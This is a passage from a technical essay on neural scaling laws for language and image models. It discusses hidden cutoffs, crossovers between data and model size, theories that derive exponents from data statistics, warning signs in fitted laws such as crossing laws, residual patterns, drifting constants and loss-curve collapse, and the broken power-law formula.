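More runs below M would not reveal the cutoff, and neither would more precise ones, because the fitted formula has no error there to detect. Detecting the cutoff requires a precise, independent estimate of the floor, E. In the example, the fitted floor is 0.053 too low. An independent estimate with an uncertainty of 0.01 would place M between about 560,000 and 2 million, but one with an uncertainty of 0.06 would be compatible with no cutoff.

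In general, the error in the fitted floor equals (N/M)^α times the fitted power-law term at size N. With α = 0.3, the error is 25% of that term if the largest run is at a hundredth of M and 6% if it is at a ten-thousandth. Floors fitted for language models are far less precise than this. The original and corrected fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs give floors 0.13 nats apart, which is more than the excess loss due to limited size at 100 billion parameters.

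This is a problem for a proposal by Maloney and colleagues, who ask whether experimenters could measure M for language models by checking if a formula that includes M fits better. In their formula for well-regularized models with N and D below M, M appears only in a constant, −1/M^α, multiplied by an overall factor. The constant is detectable in their noise-free model because the floor is known to be zero. With real text, the floor has to be fitted, and the constant would be indistinguishable from it. Their formula also has a term proportional to 1 − D/M, which a floor can't absorb, but it applies only when the learner has more than M features and is short of data. Even then, it changes the shape of the curve noticeably only once D is within roughly a factor of ten of M.

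Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a problem with real text where both the floor and the cutoff are known. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone, which it passes through a bottleneck of width N. They measured the model's regret, which is how much worse it fits the sample than the same model without a bottleneck, so the floor is zero by construction. The theory predicts that the regret reaches zero once N equals the number of distinct tokens in the sample, which anyone can count. Experiments on subsets of the text collections WikiText-2 and OpenWebText agreed closely with the predicted curves.

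The frequency of a token in these collections falls roughly as its rank to the power −0.94, which is close to the −1 that corresponds to α = 0 in the simple formula. At exactly −1 there is no power law at any scale. If M is the number of distinct tokens, the regret is proportional to ln(M/N) while N is much smaller than M, and its local slope is 1/ln(M/N). The slope therefore depends only on N/M, and is 0.14 when N is a thousandth of M and 0.22 when N is a hundredth of M. A straight line fitted to a short range of N would give an exponent that holds only for that range. This example is a favourable one because regret measures how well the model fits text it has already seen, whereas an experimenter cannot set the floor to zero for new text.

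### Crossovers between resources

A power law in one resource can also end because another resource has become the limit. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two regimes for data and two for model size.

In the resolution-limited regime, one resource is effectively unlimited and the growing one is scarce. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs, more examples cover that surface more finely. The typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples, so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. The loss falls as some power of this distance, so its scaling exponent is proportional to 1/d, and in practice it is usually below 1. Extra parameters have the same effect because the model can use them to divide the surface into smaller pieces.

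In a variance-limited regime, one resource is fixed and the other is already plentiful and still growing. With a fixed model and ever more data, the loss approaches the best value that the model can reach. The excess above that value comes from the random choice of training examples, which contributes variance proportional to 1/D, so the exponent is 1 regardless of the dataset or architecture. For model size, the same argument gives an excess proportional to 1/width in deep networks, where width is roughly the square root of the number of parameters.

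Bahri and colleagues observed all four regimes in networks trained on standard image datasets. The evidence is better for the universal exponent of 1 than for the exponent's link to dimension d. When one network learned from another, which let the experimenters set d, the exponent was close to 4/d. The relationship was less clear on real images.

If the dataset size D grows while the number of parameters N stays fixed, the loss should first follow a shallow power law and then approach a plateau, with the remaining gap shrinking as 1/D. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) derives where this change happens for a model in which each example contains only a few of the possible features, and the exponents for data (α_D) and model size (α_N) differ. The crossover comes when the number of parameters matches the number of features that have appeared in the data, which means N ∝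 D^(α_D/α_N). After rescaling by this rule, the loss curves for different combinations of N and D all fell on a single curve.

This kind of ending is much easier to anticipate than the one at M because it occurs at every model size, so an experimenter can find it in a grid of small runs and extrapolate its position to larger models. With the corrected constants for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the crossover at about 1.1 trillion tokens. By then, the local slope of the excess loss against data has fallen by half, from 0.37 to 0.18, and at ten times as many tokens it is 0.11.

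Bahri and colleagues expect the gap to the plateau to then shrink as 1/D, whereas in the five-constant formula it shrinks as D^−0.37 however much data there is. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 also gives 1/D. The difference matters for developers who train small models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal amount, because the benefit of extra data would run out sooner if the gap shrinks as 1/D. Bahri and colleagues did not prove their result for training on small random batches, and they assume that settings such as the batch size stay fixed as the data grow.

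### Exponents derived from the data

Some recent theories try to calculate the exponent from properties of the data instead of fitting it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the amount of training text, using two measurements. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. They find that it falls as n^−β. A sample of D tokens has random noise of about 1/√D in any such correlation, so a model can learn to use only tokens within a distance

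n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is how much the next token's unpredictability falls as the model uses more of the preceding tokens. When the model uses n preceding tokens, the unpredictability that more context could still remove is proportional to n^−γ. If the model quickly learns everything within its range n*, the excess loss is proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they are 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141 ± 0.025. Both predictions match the learning curves of small transformers over most of the range tested, without any constants fitted to those curves. Cagnetta and colleagues also checked the assumption about fast learning and found that, for ranges of up to 12 tokens,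 the error within the range fell faster than the total excess loss.

This theory is mainly about the slope, but it also implies that the power law should fail when n* approaches the context length, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. The models in these experiments used a few tens of tokens. With the TinyStories value of β, going from 30 tokens to 128 takes about 13 times as much data, which a small experiment could reach. Going from 30 to 100,000, a context length more typical of current systems, would take about 1.6 million times as much.

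The WikiText measurements hint at an earlier change. The correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first because their models' range stayed within that distance. The theory implies that the loss curve should change slope once there is enough training data for the model to use tokens more than 32 places back. Counting pairs of tokens takes very little compute compared with training, so an experimenter could predict this break before the training run that would show it. However, the prediction would also need γ at longer distances, and measuring γ requires a well-trained model. Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the theory only on text up to a few sentences long, so it is unclear whether it holds for longer text.

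In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive the slopes of scaling laws but no point where the laws must end. They treat learning as the gradual coverage of an infinite list of patterns whose frequency falls as k^−(1+α), where k is the pattern's rank. A model learns the patterns up to some rank, and its excess loss is the total frequency of the rest. A pattern of frequency p becomes learnable after about 1/p examples, which gives an exponent of α/(1+α) for data. The exponents for model size and training time also depend on how efficient the architecture and the optimizer are. The resource that leaves the largest error determines the loss, so a law in one resource stops when another resource leaves a larger error. If all resources grow together, the law continues forever. In tests on artificial data with α = 0.5, the number of learned patterns grew as D^0.65, where D is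 the number of examples, close to the predicted D^0.67. The theory doesn't rule out a finite list, and cutting the list off at rank M would bring back the simple formula and its hidden end.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to explain why the data would contain power laws. The explanation uses percolation theory, which describes how random links join points into clusters. Each cluster represents a group of inputs that call for the same behaviour. At a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and a model learns the clusters roughly from the largest down. Below that density, very large clusters become exponentially rare. A model would learn those clusters first, so this cutoff should distort the beginning of the loss curve more than the end. Above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and the theory turns into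 the resolution-limited picture of Bahri and colleagues. Brill predicts a data-scaling exponent of 0.5, compared with the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained for language models.

### Why M is unknown for real text

Nobody has measured M for text, and the obvious methods fail. One is to look for the end of the power law in the data. Maloney and colleagues calculated how the variance of images and of Wikipedia text divides among independent directions. From about the tenth direction on, the variances followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude and then dropped sharply. But the drop came where the number of examples or input features ran out, and adding more of either moved it further along. This kind of measurement therefore shows only that M is larger than the sample.

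Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension, the d of the resolution-limited picture, from the distances between neighbouring data points. It helps predict a power law's slope but not where the power law ends, because in simulations by Maloney and colleagues it varied with α but not with M.

Their model also predicted an end to the power law that did not occur with real images. They used the model to generate artificial data with 784 input features and passed these through a nonlinear layer. The loss stopped improving once the number of examples exceeded 784. When they repeated the experiment with real 784-pixel images of handwritten sevens and nines, the loss kept following its power law well past 784 examples. This is probably because the artificial inputs had lost information about the latent features, while the pixels of a real image still contain nearly everything needed to recognize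 the digit.

Forecasting also requires converting M, which counts features, into a number of parameters. Brill considers two conversions, one in which usable features grow in proportion to the number of parameters P and another in which they grow as P^0.387. If M were a billion and the constants of proportionality were 1, a model would reach the end of the power law at a billion parameters by the first conversion and at about 10^23 by the second. The features may also change during training. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) points out that once a network learns its own features, the spectrum at the start of training no longer predicts the scaling law. The forecast would need the spectrum after training, which doesn't exist yet for the planned large run.

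Most of these models omit nearly everything that can go wrong in practice. The learner of Maloney and colleagues has fixed random features and a squared-error loss, and it is solved exactly rather than trained with an optimizer, as if compute were unlimited. It therefore can't show failures caused by a poor learning rate, a change in the data mixture or unstable training. Maloney and colleagues also assume that M is finite rather than deriving it. Zou and colleagues assume an infinite list instead, and as long as the floor is unknown, results from training runs below M can't be used to distinguish the two assumptions.

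## Warning signs inside the data used for the fit

Experimenters can check a fitted law without knowing where it must end. They can compare it with other laws fitted to similar runs, look for patterns in its errors, and refit it with some of the runs left out. They can also check it against the loss curves recorded during training and independent evidence about the floor. These checks take little compute because the runs already exist. Many failures leave a trace at small scale, but these checks can't reveal the ones that don't, such as the hidden cutoff in the simple feature model.

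### Two laws that contradict each other

One check is to take two laws that constrain the same loss, write both in terms of one scale variable, and find where they cross. The laws pass if the crossing stays well beyond the target scale even when the exponents vary within their errors.

Kaplan and colleagues found a crossing of this kind in their own results in 2020. One of their laws gave the loss for a compute budget C, and another gave the loss for D tokens of data:

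L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

C is in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The first law assumes the best model size for the budget. The second describes a large model that stops training before it overfits. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grows as C^0.73. This leaves little of the budget for data, which grows only as

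D = 2 × 10^10 · C^0.27

A run that sees each token once should not be able to beat the loss that the second law allows for its amount of data. But if we substitute D into the second law, that limit falls as C^−0.026, about half as fast as the loss in the first law. The compute law starts above the limit and eventually passes below it:

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Tokens | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss the data allow |
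|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1 million | 834 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They called these numbers highly uncertain, by a factor of ten in either direction. The constants above give 11,000 petaflop-days, 1.2 trillion parameters, 250 billion tokens and 1.67 nats. With the paper's second version of the data formula, 4 × 10^10 · C^0.26, the crossing moves to 110,000 petaflop-days and 1.49 nats.

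The crossing moves so easily because the two lines are nearly parallel. Their slopes, 0.050 and 0.026, differ by only 0.024, so a 5% change in the larger slope changes the difference by about 10%. The next table shows the effect of changing one exponent at a time while holding the predictions at 1 petaflop-day fixed.

| Change | Crossing (petaflop-days) |
|---|---|
| None | 11,000 |
| Compute exponent 5% higher | 4,700 |
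| Compute exponent 5% lower | 33,000 |
| Model-size exponent 5% higher | 3,500 |
| Model-size exponent 5% lower | 53,000 |

The model-size exponent has a large effect because it and the data exponent must sum to 1. Changing the model-size exponent of 0.73 by 5% changes the data exponent of 0.27 by almost 14%.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same contradiction in models that generate small images, and the same sensitivity to a 5% change in the model-size exponent. It also points out that two pure power laws with different slopes always cross somewhere. A crossing is therefore a warning only if it is close to the scale one wants to predict.

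Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must break down at or before the crossing. They conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case the loss there, about 1.7 nats per token, would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the lowest loss a model could reach. Henighan and colleagues noticed that the loss curves of larger models lie closer to the limit set by the data. They suggested instead that the compute trend would bend near the crossing and then follow that limit.

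The conclusion was right, but a third law, for model size, failed at a much smaller compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the 2020 law with their own analysis at 10^21 operations, or about 12 petaflop-days. The 2020 law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and their analysis gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss. This budget is about 1/900 of the budget at the crossing, so the contradiction, as with Fermi's theory, gave an upper limit far above the actual point of failure.

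This history also weakens the conjecture about entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal amount of data grows roughly as C^0.5. Replacing 0.27 with 0.5 and changing nothing else makes the two lines almost parallel, and they cross at about 10^39 petaflop-days. A crossing that depends so strongly on how developers divide their compute is unlikely to measure a property of language.

Differences in training conditions can cause false alarms. Henighan and colleagues plotted the data law alongside loss curves from newer language models, which were trained on slightly different text and with twice the context length. They allowed a 2% error in the loss to account for these differences. With the constants of Kaplan and colleagues, a 2% shift in one of the laws changes the compute at which the laws cross by more than a factor of two.

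### Patterns in the residuals

A residual is the difference between a measured loss and the fitted one, usually taken between their logarithms. The experimenter plots the residuals separately against N, D and C. In a good fit, they scatter around zero with no visible pattern and vary no more than the losses of runs that differ only in random seed. Zhao recommends inspecting residuals as well as the exponent, because a systematic pattern may indicate a missed regime change, an effect of the data mixture or a problem with the optimizer.

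McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) provide a clear example in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, which tests whether language models can run on cheap hardware that makes arithmetic errors. They simulated these errors by dropping each block of four products in the main matrix multiplications with probability p, during both training and use. They trained models of 7.9 million to 930 million parameters at 17 values of p from 0 to 0.2, with two random seeds for each combination of model size, training length and p.

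The standard five-constant form fitted the runs without faults. For runs with faults, the residuals traced a clear curve when plotted against N. McCourt and colleagues therefore replaced the model-size term with

exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), where n = ln(N / 40 million)

If α₂ is zero, this is an ordinary power law with exponent α₁. Otherwise the local exponent is α₁ + 2α₂n, which changes steadily with size. The fitted α₂ was positive and grew with p before levelling off, so larger models improved faster than a power law would predict. Adding the α₂ term reduced the residuals to about the size of the variation between runs.

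A wrong floor can also bend a plot of excess loss. McCourt and colleagues could not determine the floor from their runs, because even in the largest ones the excess loss from limited size was still about half of the floor. They fixed it at 1.55 nats, the value the fault-free runs favoured, for every p. If faults raise the floor, 1.55 is too low for the faulty runs, which would make their curves flatten with size. The observed curves steepen, so a raised floor is not the cause. The curvature also appeared in the raw data after McCourt and colleagues subtracted the effect of limited data. In 1,500 refits to resampled runs, α₂ was almost uncorrelated with the other constants.

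The residuals showed that the old form was wrong, but they didn't identify one that is safe to extrapolate. With a positive α₂, the local exponent keeps growing, so the formula eventually predicts that a faulty model will outperform a fault-free model of the same size. McCourt and colleagues consider two other ways the trend could continue. The faulty models' performance could approach that of fault-free models, or a higher floor could cancel their gains. They estimate that testing which is right would take about 10^26 operations.

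Checking the residuals against one variable at a time can miss a pattern that involves two. The additive formula that Videau and colleagues tested had an R² (the share of the variation in the losses that a fit explains) above 0.99 on held-out runs inside the grid. But its errors formed a saddle when plotted over N and D together. They were close to zero in the middle and had opposite signs in neighbouring corners, reaching several percent where the model was very large or very small for its data.

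We would expect a saddle if N and D interact, which an additive formula assumes they don't. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures the interaction, is exactly zero in any such formula. Videau and colleagues estimated this derivative from neighbouring runs and found it nonzero across the whole grid. This test is stronger than a residual plot because a nonzero result rules out every additive formula, whatever its exponents or extra terms. But the test needs a dense grid, and second derivatives amplify noise.

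The additive formula still had an R² of 0.955 when it was fitted only to small models and short training runs along two edges of the grid, but its predictions for the largest runs were off by 14.6% on average. The version with an interaction term was off by 1.2%.

Flexible fitting methods can help find patterns that a scaling formula misses, without requiring a guess at their shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' runs with the five-constant formula and with two methods that assume no particular formula, a small neural network and kernel regression. The flexible methods predicted held-out runs better, so the formula must be missing some structure. That structure need not affect every use of the law, since the neural network and the formula agreed fairly well on how to divide compute between model size and data.

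Residuals can also look wrong because of a clerical error. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed leave residuals visibly off centre, which Besiroglu and colleagues traced mostly to rounding. Hoffmann's paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this difference inflates the data term by 13%, or about 0.04 nats, which is more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Restoring the missing digits improved the log-likelihood by 87% as much as a complete refit did.

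Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and discard a real warning as an outlier. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because their losses were far too high, in some cases 70% above those of runs with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Nobody has explained these losses, but the runs are in one of the extreme regions where Videau and colleagues later found that the additive formula fails.

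### Drift in the exponent or the floor

If a scaling law holds throughout the fit window, its constants should not depend on which part of the window is used. One can test this by refitting without the smallest or largest runs, much as Kaupužs and Melnik did with small Ising grids. The constants should stay within their error bars, which widen as runs are removed.

If the apparent exponent drifts with scale, the direction of the drift hints at the cause. Subtracting too low a floor from the loss makes the exponent fall with scale, while too high a floor makes it rise. For example, suppose the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues are exact and data are unlimited, but the original floor of 1.69 is subtracted instead of 1.82. The apparent exponent is then 0.28 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, 0.23 over the next tenfold increase and 0.16 over the one after that, even though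 the scaling law still holds.

An interactive web page, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, lets readers try the procedure themselves. Its data come from midtraining, a stage in which developers continue training an existing model on a new mixture of data. For each mixture and learning rate, the page fits

L(C) = E + A · (C / 10^18)^−α

to the loss on mathematical text. The fit uses models with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations. The page then plots its predictions next to the measured losses at 10^21 and 10^22, extrapolation factors of about 3 and 33. A slider removes the largest runs from the fit. According to the page, predictions get worse when the cutoff drops to 2 × 10^20, and the fit collapses at lower cutoffs.

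A collapse like this is not evidence that the law has a break, because a little noise can move the floor and exponent a long way together when only a few budgets are left. Fitting a formula with three constants requires a wide range of budgets. The experimenter has to compare any drift with the uncertainty of each refit. The page's option to fit a straight line avoids the instability, but the line has no floor, so it predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

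*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an example of a stable fit from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The fitted curve is S-shaped and rises to a ceiling. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the fit to the full run gave a ceiling of 0.655. Fits that stopped at 50,000 hours gave 0.645, whether they started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 hours. The steepness constant varied a little more, between 1.56 and 1.70. These windows overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent measurements would be. The comparison between half the run and the full run is the most useful, because it mimics a forecast.

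In some real fits, the fitted line changes across the data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) split each fit window in two and fitted the halves separately. The later slope was smaller in every case, even though each half covered only about a factor of two in the amount of training and the full fits had a high R². Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the lowest losses in their experiment separately over three ranges of compute and got three different lines. They noted that this curvature might make even smaller models optimal at large budgets, but left it out of their analysis. Their plot shows total loss, and a loss floor alone would bend that curve, so the curvature by itself doesn't show that the law for excess loss was failing.

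Drift can also explain why two research groups disagree. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to generate artificial losses for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, about the range that Kaplan and colleagues had used. It also left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back, as Kaplan and colleagues had. A power law fitted to these losses largely reproduced the 2020 rule for model size. On this account, Kaplan and colleagues mistook the local slope of a curve for a constant exponent of 0.73 because most of their models were small.

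The way researchers count parameters can create drift when nothing is wrong with the law. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* works out what happens if the loss is an exact power law in N but the experimenter plots it against N + c. The apparent exponent becomes

α · (N + c) / N

If α is 0.35 and c is 50 million, it falls from 0.53 at 100 million parameters to 0.37 at 1 billion and 0.35 at 10 billion. In real models c also grows with width, but the effect is similar. This effect fades as models grow, whereas the drift caused by a floor that is too low gets worse.

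Very small models can also depart from a trend for reasons that don't matter at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues excluded one-layer networks from their compute fit because the data had a visible lump where the best model changed from one layer to two. Henighan and colleagues found that image models with about 10,000 parameters did worse than the trend, possibly because each had to handle a context of about 3,000 tokens. Dropping such runs is reasonable if the fitted constants then stabilize, but if the constants keep changing as more runs are dropped, the small models were not the problem.

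In other cases the constants drift because the runs can't determine them. Suppose every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the five-constant formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α) / N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. A and B can change a lot from one refit to the next without affecting any prediction at the same ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) derives the same weakness for the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, and finds that it worsens when the model sizes are close together. An experimenter should therefore check whether the predicted loss drifts between refits, rather than whether the individual constants do. But if the planned run uses a different ratio, the unstable constants matter too.

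Holding out random runs mostly tests interpolation, because those runs cover the same range of scales as the runs used for the fit. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) fitted a formula with seven constants to 203 models. When a random fifth of the runs were held out, the error on them was 0.40%, almost identical to the error on the runs in the fit. The paper also plotted the exponents as more and more of the highest-loss runs were removed, which is a better test of whether the law is changing with scale.

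### Loss curves that fail to collapse

The checks so far use only the final loss of each run. A training run also records its loss thousands of times along the way, and these curves can reveal problems that the final losses hide. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled the curves from models of different sizes so that they could lay them on top of one another. If x is the fraction of training completed, the normalized loss is

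ℓ(x) = [L(x) − E] / [L(1) − E]

Every curve ends at ℓ = 1. A value of 1.5 means the excess loss at that point was 1.5 times its final value. The curves "collapse" if they coincide for all model sizes.

The five-constant formula explains why they should. At fraction x of training, the model has seen xD tokens, so the excess loss is A/N^α + B/(xD)^β. If each model has the optimal amount of data, then αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and N cancels out of the ratio:

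ℓ(x) = [1 + (α/β) · x^−β] / [1 + α/β]

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, every model's excess loss a tenth of the way through training would be 1.64 times its final value. This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which changes the shape of the curve, but Qiu and colleagues found that the curves still collapse onto a single curve if every model follows the same schedule.

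They compared the spread between the normalized curves with the random variation between seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, the spread was smaller than the seed variation for up to the last half of training. The spread can be this small because each curve is divided by its own final excess loss, which cancels much of that run's random variation. The experiments covered transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters, trained on images and chess games, and simpler networks trained on an artificial task.

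In their most useful test, Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose a wrong rule for the learning rate. They normally used μP, a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate as a network gets wider, but in the simpler networks they replaced it with one learning rate for all widths. The curves no longer collapsed, even among small models whose final losses were virtually identical under the two rules. A scaling law fitted to those final losses would not have revealed the problem. They also broke the collapse in the chess models by letting the training data grow as N^1.2 instead of N^1.02, which made the scaling law only slightly worse.

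How well the curves collapse also depends on the assumed floor. Suppose the true normalized value at some point is 1.64, but the assumed floor is 0.13 nats too low. The normalized value will then be about 1.56 for a model with a final excess loss of 0.8 nats, and about 1.36 for one with 0.16 nats. In the image experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the floor from the scaling-law fit gave the best collapse. They also proved that differentiable curves can collapse in this way only if the lowest losses, after subtracting the floor, follow a power law in compute. A good collapse therefore supports the law within the range of sizes tested, which in these experiments was only a factor of eight.

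Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the test to language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves collapse if models of different sizes share the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter and optimizer timescale, which is roughly the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. The loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse because the models differ in tokens per parameter and optimizer timescale. Those differences are by design, so the lack of collapse would be a false alarm for someone checking whether a scaling law is failing.

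Bergsma and colleagues' results about the floor differ from those of Qiu and colleagues. Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment when they subtracted nothing, even though text certainly has a floor above zero. Until someone explains the difference, good alignment is poor evidence for a particular value of the floor.

Bergsma and colleagues also used collapse to monitor a run in progress. The smoothed training loss of their first 1.8-billion-parameter model rose only after 90% of training, but its curve had already begun to diverge from that of a 500-million-parameter model at around 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the reference curve closely.

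The final loss is unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues estimated it by choosing the value that best aligned the stretch between 25% and 50% of training with the reference. This procedure would probably hide part of a fault that began before or during that stretch. They also saw harmless deviations. Some small ones early in training probably came from differences in warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises. Some larger models deviated late in training because their training loss improved unusually fast, while their loss on held-out text stayed on the forecast. It is therefore safer to check the loss on held-out text before concluding that the law has failed.

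### A floor that conflicts with other evidence

If the floor is the entropy of natural text, as Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it, the fitted value should agree with other evidence about the same text. The simplest evidence is the lowest loss any model has reached, since the floor can't be higher than that. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte from publicly released models. The best of the reference models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so the fitted floor passes this check. But any value from 0 to 0.638 would pass, including one low enough to ruin a forecast at large scale.

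A two-sided check needs a second estimate of the floor, and the two estimates should differ by little compared with the excess loss above the floor, which is what a scaling law predicts. Henighan and colleagues extrapolated the loss of their image models to unlimited data and to unlimited compute. They got 599 and 602 nats per image for images of 8 by 8 pixels, and 2,013 and 2,023 for 16 by 16 pixels. They considered these values quite similar, and each pair differs by only about 0.5%. At 1 petaflop-day, however, their fits give an excess of about 4.2 nats for the smaller images and 43 nats for the larger ones, so the two floors differ by about 70% of the excess for the smaller images and 23% for the larger ones.

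The true floor is known for some tasks. Henighan and colleagues trained models on mathematical problems with a single correct answer, where a perfect predictor would have no uncertainty and the floor is therefore zero. A fitted floor well above zero on such a task would be a sign that the formula is wrong or that the runs are too small to show where the curve levels off.

For text, other estimates are difficult to compare because they may measure different things. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) took several trained models and extrapolated their loss to unlimited context. For C4, the collection of web text, this gave:

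| Model family | Estimated floor (nats per token) | Estimated floor (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.35 | 0.76 |
| OLMo | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Qwen | 2.48 | 0.84 |
| DCLM | 2.70 | 0.71 |

DCLM has the highest estimate per token and the lowest per character. Models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so comparing nats per token across models can make estimates appear to conflict when they don't. All four values are also far above the 1.87 nats that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* obtained for C4. They may still be consistent with it, because extrapolating a finished model to longer contexts doesn't remove the loss caused by its limited size and training data.

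Measurements by Cagnetta and colleagues imply that, even with the same tokenizer, a model limited to 1,000 tokens of context has a higher floor than one that can use 8,000. The kind of text also matters. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* gives an OLMo estimate of 0.69 bits per character for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. A disagreement can be treated as a warning only if the text, units and context length match.

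When no outside estimate is available, an experimenter can at least check whether different formulas agree about the floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 models trained on computer code. The five-constant formula gave a floor of 0.22 with an average error of 1.03%, while a more flexible formula gave a floor of zero with an average error of 0.82%. This disagreement shows that the runs can't determine the floor. The better fit is weak evidence that code has no floor, because the two errors are close and the runs lie far from the region where the formulas disagree.

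| Warning sign | Data needed | Failure it can reveal | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laws cross near the target scale | Two fitted laws that constrain the same loss, with errors on their exponents | At least one law, or the rule connecting them, fails before the crossing | A small error in an exponent or a mismatch in data or context length |
| Residuals form a pattern | Runs that vary N and D separately, with repeated seeds | A formula of the wrong form, such as one with a missing interaction or curvature | Rounded constants, an optimizer that stopped too early or uneven tuning |
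| The exponent or floor drifts as runs drop out | Enough runs over a wide range of scales to refit on parts of it | A wrong floor or a gradual change of regime | Parameter counting, or too few runs to determine the constants |
| Normalized loss curves do not collapse | Complete loss curves from several model sizes | A recipe that scales badly, even if final losses look normal | Intended differences in tokens per parameter, schedule or optimizer timescale |
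| The fitted floor conflicts with other evidence | The best achieved loss or a second estimate of the floor for the same text | A wrong floor, which distorts long extrapolations | Different tokenizers, units or context lengths |

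## Broken power laws and the limits of fitting a break

When residuals or drifting constants show that a power law bends inside the fit window, an experimenter can fit a formula that includes the bend. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general formula of this kind, which often extrapolates well once the fit window includes the break. How close the runs must come to a break before a fit can locate it depends mostly on how sharp the break is.

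### The formula

For a loss or score y and a scale variable x, the broken power law is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ), multiplied over the breaks i = 1 to n

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of breaks, which join n + 1 power-law segments |
| a | The value that y approaches at unlimited scale (the floor, if y is a loss) |
| b | The height of the first segment |
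| c₀ | The exponent of the first segment |
| cᵢ | The change in the exponent at break i |
| dᵢ | The scale at which break i lies |
| fᵢ | The width of break i: a value near zero gives a sharp corner, a large value a gradual bend |

With no breaks, the formula is the usual power law with a floor. Each break adds three constants, so the formula has six with one break and nine with two. Each break's exponent is added to those before it. If c₀ is 0.3 and c₁ is 0.2, y − a falls with an exponent of 0.3 before the break and 0.5 after it. If c₁ is −0.5 instead, y rises after the break. On a task where the smallest models can only guess, the curve starts flat, so c₀ is zero and a + b is the score for guessing.

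Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysics, where broken power laws are common. Their example is a measurement of cosmic rays by the DAMPE satellite, which Ambrosi, An and colleagues published in *Direct detection of a break in the teraelectronvolt cosmic-ray spectrum* (2017). According to *Latest results from the DAMPE space mission* (2022), a smoothly broken power law fits the energies of electrons and positrons between 25 GeV and 4,600 GeV better than a single power law does, with a break at about 900 GeV. The data extend to five times the energy of the break, so the physicists were describing a break they had measured on both sides, which is a different problem from forecasting one from data below it.

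### Curves that simpler formulas cannot produce

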